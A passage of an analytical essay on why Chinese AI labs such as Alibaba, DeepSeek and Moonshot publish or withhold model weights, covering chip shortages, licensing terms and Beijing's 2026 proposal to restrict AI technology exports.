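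One likely motive was revenue. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba started charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code, around the same time. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's proprietary Qwen3.7-Max can run for 35 hours autonomously* points instead to the departure of several Qwen team leaders earlier in the year, which many analysts had feared would lead to closed models. The team may have lost its strongest advocates of open models, though the Max line was already closed when they left.

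Alibaba had kept its best models private while Moonshot, which had recently published Kimi K3, and Z.ai traded the lead among open models. Then, on August 3, Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights the following week. They came out on August 12, the first weights Alibaba had released for a Max model.

According to Qwen's model card, the downloadable version handles only text, while the version on Alibaba's cloud also accepts images and has built-in tools. Liang says DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes the same model it serves. The card recommends the API to anyone who wants an easier setup. Stored at one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill the memory of roughly seventeen H200 chips. Few companies own such a system, so most users need a cloud provider to run the model.

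Alibaba also tried to influence whose cloud customers would use to run the model. Under the custom license, a company that sells access to the model, or sells an AI work assistant built on it, needs separate permission once its revenue passes $50 million in twelve months. The rule mainly targets large hosts that would compete with Alibaba's cloud. According to eWeek, it exempts internal use and many single-purpose tools, so eWeek overstates its reach by describing it as a toll that any successful business will eventually pay.

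Three months later, Alibaba's top model was closed again. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba released the model on November 16 through its API and apps only. A Korean summary of the launch, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), notes that Alibaba's announcement doesn't mention publishing the weights and promises only that smaller Qwen4 models will be open. Alibaba gave no reason there for keeping the largest model closed. It stressed safety and said it had removed training data that would make the model better at cyberattacks, but it didn't present this as a reason for withholding the weights. Officials had been asking Alibaba about foreign access to its weights since the summer, which may have played a part.

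The first of the smaller models followed on December 4. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, that accepts text, images and video. Its Apache 2.0 license permits commercial use and modification, and software for running models on personal computers already supports the model. Many of its users will never need Alibaba's cloud, but few would have paid for Qwen4-Max anyway. Publishing a model of this size costs Alibaba little and keeps developers familiar with Qwen.

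### What the chip shortage can explain

The chip controls were in force when Alibaba closed its models in the spring, when it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August and when it closed Qwen4-Max in November, so a shortage of chips alone doesn't lead a company to release its weights. Competition better explains the August release, because Kimi K3 had just drawn the attention of developers whom Alibaba wanted. It doesn't explain the November decision as well. By then Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1, which beat Qwen4-Max by 67.2 to 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Alibaba still kept its own weights private.

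Some Chinese commentators credit the controls. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying that chip restrictions pushed Chinese companies away from large closed systems and toward efficiency, and that they used open source to spread the results. This describes DeepSeek better than Alibaba, which has built two models of 2.4 trillion parameters and kept the second closed. The first model's license also fits poorly with the theory that labs publish models so that other companies will serve them on their own chips. It requires the largest hosts to ask Alibaba's permission, while a lab with that aim would welcome them.

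Scarce chips could still give Alibaba a reason to close its models. Suppose it has 10,000 chips for serving customers. It can charge $4 per chip-hour if it keeps the model exclusive, but only $3 if it publishes the model, because other hosts will compete to serve it. If demand fills every chip either way, the closed model earns $40,000 an hour and the open one $30,000. The extra customers a free model attracts add no revenue, because Alibaba has no chips left to serve them. If the closed model would instead fill only half the chips and the open one all of them, the closed model earns $20,000 an hour and the open one still earns $30,000. So the cloud-sales argument for openness works best for a company with spare computing capacity, and Lin's remark about delivery suggests that Alibaba had little.

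On this view, the chip controls may lead a start-up that can't serve its users to publish its weights, but they give a cloud company that can serve them more reason to run its best model only on its own chips. However, companies can also choose to keep their best models closed without a chip shortage. Meta faced no chip restrictions and has also retreated from open models, as Chang points out. Any company has a motive to keep its best model exclusive if customers will pay extra for it, as Yao's office worker does.

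Alibaba doesn't appear to charge a premium for exclusive access to its best model. The closed Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, 25% less than Qwen3.8-Max at $2 and $6. It also activates about 25% fewer parameters per token, 71 billion instead of 95 billion. If computing costs fell in the same proportion, Alibaba earns roughly as much per chip as it did when anyone could download its best model. Cheap rivals such as Kimi may be keeping it from charging more.

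## The Chinese government: support for open source and control over exports

The Chinese government was encouraging open-source AI five years before the US chip controls began, so the controls can't have started this policy, though they may have strengthened it. Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for "open source and openness" repeated a phrase from China's national AI plan of 2017. In 2017 the phrase meant sharing software and technical advances across industries, since today's large language models did not yet exist. Officials now use it for published weights as well.

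### The official case for openness

Xi set out four principles for AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17. The first was openness and shared benefit, and the second was security and controllability. He presented AI as a public good and promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. A day earlier, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The State Council, China's cabinet, had set a similar aim in its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, which call for "helping Global South countries strengthen their AI capabilities".

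In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce mentioned foreign restrictions to justify its own export controls. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer text from the state broadcaster CCTV, the ministry's spokesperson said that all major economies have such controls to some degree and that China was following international practice. The spokesperson gave a separate reason for supporting open source, to build an "innovation ecosystem" around it.

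In 2018, weeks after the US sanctioned the telecoms company ZTE, Xi also warned a group of senior scientists that China could not count on getting chips and other key technology from abroad. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, begins her account of China's openness with this episode. Her account appears in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of essays from the Asia Society. In her view, US pressure led Beijing to develop critical technology at home while keeping its links to innovators abroad. DeepSeek's success in late 2024 then persuaded officials to make openness a larger part of AI policy.

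On that account, the labs adopted open source before the government backed it. By the time of the AI Plus opinions, Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models for two years and DeepSeek's R1 was seven months old. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed course because of a competitor. Its product director, Li Zixuan, told ChinaTalk that after R1 its managers saw that "you can be really famous for open sourcing your model" and still earn money from the API. He added that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu had to release open models to enter that market.

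Lab leaders told Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society, that the government was not pressing them to close their models. They said Alibaba kept some models closed for commercial reasons. Graylin also reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation reflects an expectation of state support, so company and government decisions may become harder to tell apart.

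### Chinese arguments that link openness to US restrictions

Chinese scholars and party media connect open source to foreign pressure more directly than these official statements do. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in the party magazine People's Tribune in June 2025 that open source gives China technological autonomy and draws on a worldwide network of developers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, applies his argument to chips: China cannot match American hardware, so it publishes its models and lets developers everywhere improve them. This makes up for only part of the chip shortage. Outside developers can adapt a finished model and write tools for it, but the lab still needs its own chips to train the next one.

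In a Chinese university journal in June 2026, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argue that uploading weights to a platform such as Hugging Face counts as publication, which US export rules do not restrict. In their view, Chinese models can therefore spread worldwide and will be hard for Washington to block. They expect countries that build on the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

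The US diffusion rule of January 2025 gives some support to this argument. It would have required licenses to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The US government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. However, the argument concerns the spread of Chinese models, not the supply of chips, and the government has other ways to limit the use of those models. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security restricted civilian federal agencies' purchases of DeepSeek's models.

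Zhang and Xu also explain why China might want open weights at home. A Chinese bank that uses a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model and may lose access at any time. A Chinese closed model solves the first two problems, but its owner could still withdraw it. If the bank has the weights, it can run the model offline for as long as it likes.

The danger of losing access became real that same month, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It has since restored Fable.

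Some commentators expect open source to help Chinese chips replace Nvidia's. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the party-run Global Times, quotes the industry analyst Liu Dingding, who argues that DeepSeek's newly published code for serving models on Huawei chips spares small teams the cost of adapting software written for Nvidia's. Liu says that US restrictions are already making Chinese companies reconsider how they run AI, and that these companies now have a practical alternative.

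Zhong Xinlong, of the state research institute CCID, extended the argument in his December 2026 interview with Cui. He argued that demand for serving models keeps growing, and that each service that moves to domestic hardware frees some high-end chips for training new models. Domestic chips can therefore be useful before any one of them matches the best foreign chip.

Liang Wenfeng estimates that four Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip. If so, the 16,000 Ascend chips that Huawei allocated to DeepSeek could free up about 4,000 Nvidia chips, roughly a fifth of the 20,000 or so that DeepSeek reportedly has. Zhong does not mention the US controls, though they are one reason high-end chips are scarce in China. His argument also applies to closed models, which their owners could serve on Ascend chips without publishing anything. Open models let other companies benefit too, and Zhong hopes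 that shared software will also make it cheaper to move models between different makes of Chinese chips.

The government controls or supervises many of the institutions making these arguments, so their publication suggests that officials tolerate them. It doesn't show that any ministry adopted open source for these reasons.

### From the July meetings to the October proposal

In 2026 officials praised openness but also tightened their control over Chinese AI companies. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In May legal scholars discussed open-source AI at a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic models would only have to file a notice, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls,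 and the most sensitive models would in principle stay unpublished.

In early July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu over the previous month about limiting foreign access to China's best models. The discussions covered both closed and open models, including unreleased ones, according to its sources (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Officials also considered making leaks of AI technology an offense under national security law and restricting who may invest in AI start-ups. Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried about Mythos, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and feared that Washington might use it against China.

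A Chinese model with similar abilities would be a risk to everyone, including China, if anyone could download it. *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, as saying that Beijing might come to see such models as too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Less than three weeks later, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3, a day early.

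On October 16, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry formally proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a license to export restricted ones. The proposal would prohibit exports of software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI tools that help people find vulnerabilities.

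The fullest guide to the thresholds is *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account affiliated with CCTV. It mentions training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and performance among the world's top ten, but does not explain how these tests combine. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business magazine Caixin (财新网), mentions only the parameter limit. Exports of a model of any size would be restricted if its developer trained it on what Chinese law calls "important data", and prohibited if the data was "core data".

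A restricted model can still reach foreign users in several ways. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China, as its spokesperson explained to the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Applied to the usual routes, the test gives these results:

| Route to foreign users | Treatment of a restricted model |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | Not covered |
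| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Weights that are already public | Not covered |
| New open-source release | Automatic license |
| Deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic license available |
| Other deployment on servers abroad | Ordinary license |

If a bank in Dubai wanted to run Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's closed model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on its own servers, Alibaba would need an ordinary license to send it the weights. Alibaba could sell the bank API access without a license, and it would get the license automatically if it published the weights for everyone. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max also exceed 2 trillion parameters, but the controls would not cover them because their weights are already public.

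Some of the other exceptions would help companies that cannot get enough advanced chips in China. Chinese companies could get automatic licenses to export technology for data centers they build and run abroad, for chip production at foreign factories, and for joint research that uses foreign resources. The ministry presents these exceptions as support for openness and cooperation, not as a response to US controls. The data center exception covers only centers that Chinese companies own and run, but many labs rent their foreign chips from partners.

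The ministry accepted comments until November 15. Until a revised catalogue takes effect, companies have to register before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement applies when a company sells technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control. The company has to name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value of the deal.

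DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies publicly reported to have registered. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that both had completed the registration and then gone ahead with their open-source releases and overseas licensing, but it did not name the releases. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) dates the news to October 22 and calls it an approval, which is too strong for a completed registration. DeepSeek had published a new version of V4.1 Flash and its serving software in the days before the news. Open releases continued with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 in November and a small Qwen4 model in December.

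### What Beijing wants from open weights

Cheung and Wang see Beijing's support for open weights as a hedge against the US chip controls. It lets China make up for weak hardware with software, gives domestic chipmakers models to work with, and takes advantage of Washington's lack of legal power over published weights. These benefits are real, but the evidence that they motivate Beijing is weaker. Cheung and Wang rely on the founders of DeepSeek and Zhipu for the compute gap and on scholars for the legal argument. They also acknowledge that companies have their own reasons to publish. Part of the compute gap comes from spending. The four largest US technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts invested under $40 billion.

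They were more accurate in August, when they expected China to regulate models by level of risk, as the October proposal does. But the proposal is less strict on open models than Chen's plan, which would require a security assessment for frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones unpublished. Companies may have had some influence on this. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns about earlier versions.

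In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert (2026), who follow open models for the newsletter Interconnects, call the alarm over the proposal "overblown" because open-source technology would get automatic approval. They also report a suggestion that the proposal's real purpose is to prevent sales like that of Manus. The proposal's text gives this some support. It requires companies to register when a foreign owner takes control of their technology, and it would put more obstacles in the way of a private transfer of weights than of publication. These rules make more sense if Beijing mainly wants to stop foreign companies from buying Chinese technology for themselves than if it mainly worries about foreigners misusing Chinese models, since anyone can download a published model.

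Still, the ministry could later change who qualifies for an automatic license. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, even though it is not doing so.

Beijing also has commercial reasons to let Chinese labs sell abroad. Graylin found that the labs earn little at home from chatbots and other text services, so they increasingly depend on foreign customers for growth. The exemption for APIs protects that income. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the exemption could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving the government more oversight of technology transfers.

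In July, Graylin was puzzled that labs reported no pressure to close their models even though the press was describing talks about restrictions. He offered three explanations: officials had not yet told the labs, the government was divided, or the planned restrictions were narrower than a general move to closed weights. The October proposal best fits the third explanation. The first looks unlikely for Alibaba and Zhipu, which had attended the meetings, according to Reuters.

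His findings also suggest that, for training, access to foreign data centers helps Chinese labs cope with the chip shortage more directly than open weights do. Practitioners in Shanghai said that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that labs still train their best models mostly on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, through partners outside China. Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips, but Graylin's colleague Paul Triolo expects Moonshot to keep its largest training runs on Nvidia hardware as long as it can get it. Washington's November rule on identifying the users of foreign data centers threatens the labs' access to them.

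Webster thinks that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the benefits of open models against their risks. The benefits he lists include goodwill abroad, business for Chinese cloud companies and pressure on US labs' prices. He also mentions that a shortage of chips makes it hard for start-ups to serve users while training their next models. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so he infers that officials did not consider the risks unacceptable. Webster made this argument in August, and the October proposal supports it because the proposal restricts dangerous uses of AI but still leaves a way to publish large models.

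Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would change the government's mind, because officials already monitor the Chinese internet closely and the best models need hardware that few individuals could afford. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are more likely to do so. Open Chinese models still trail the best public ones in cybersecurity, and they are probably further behind Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to selected organizations. Beijing may therefore not yet have had to decide whether to let a Chinese lab publish a model that capable.
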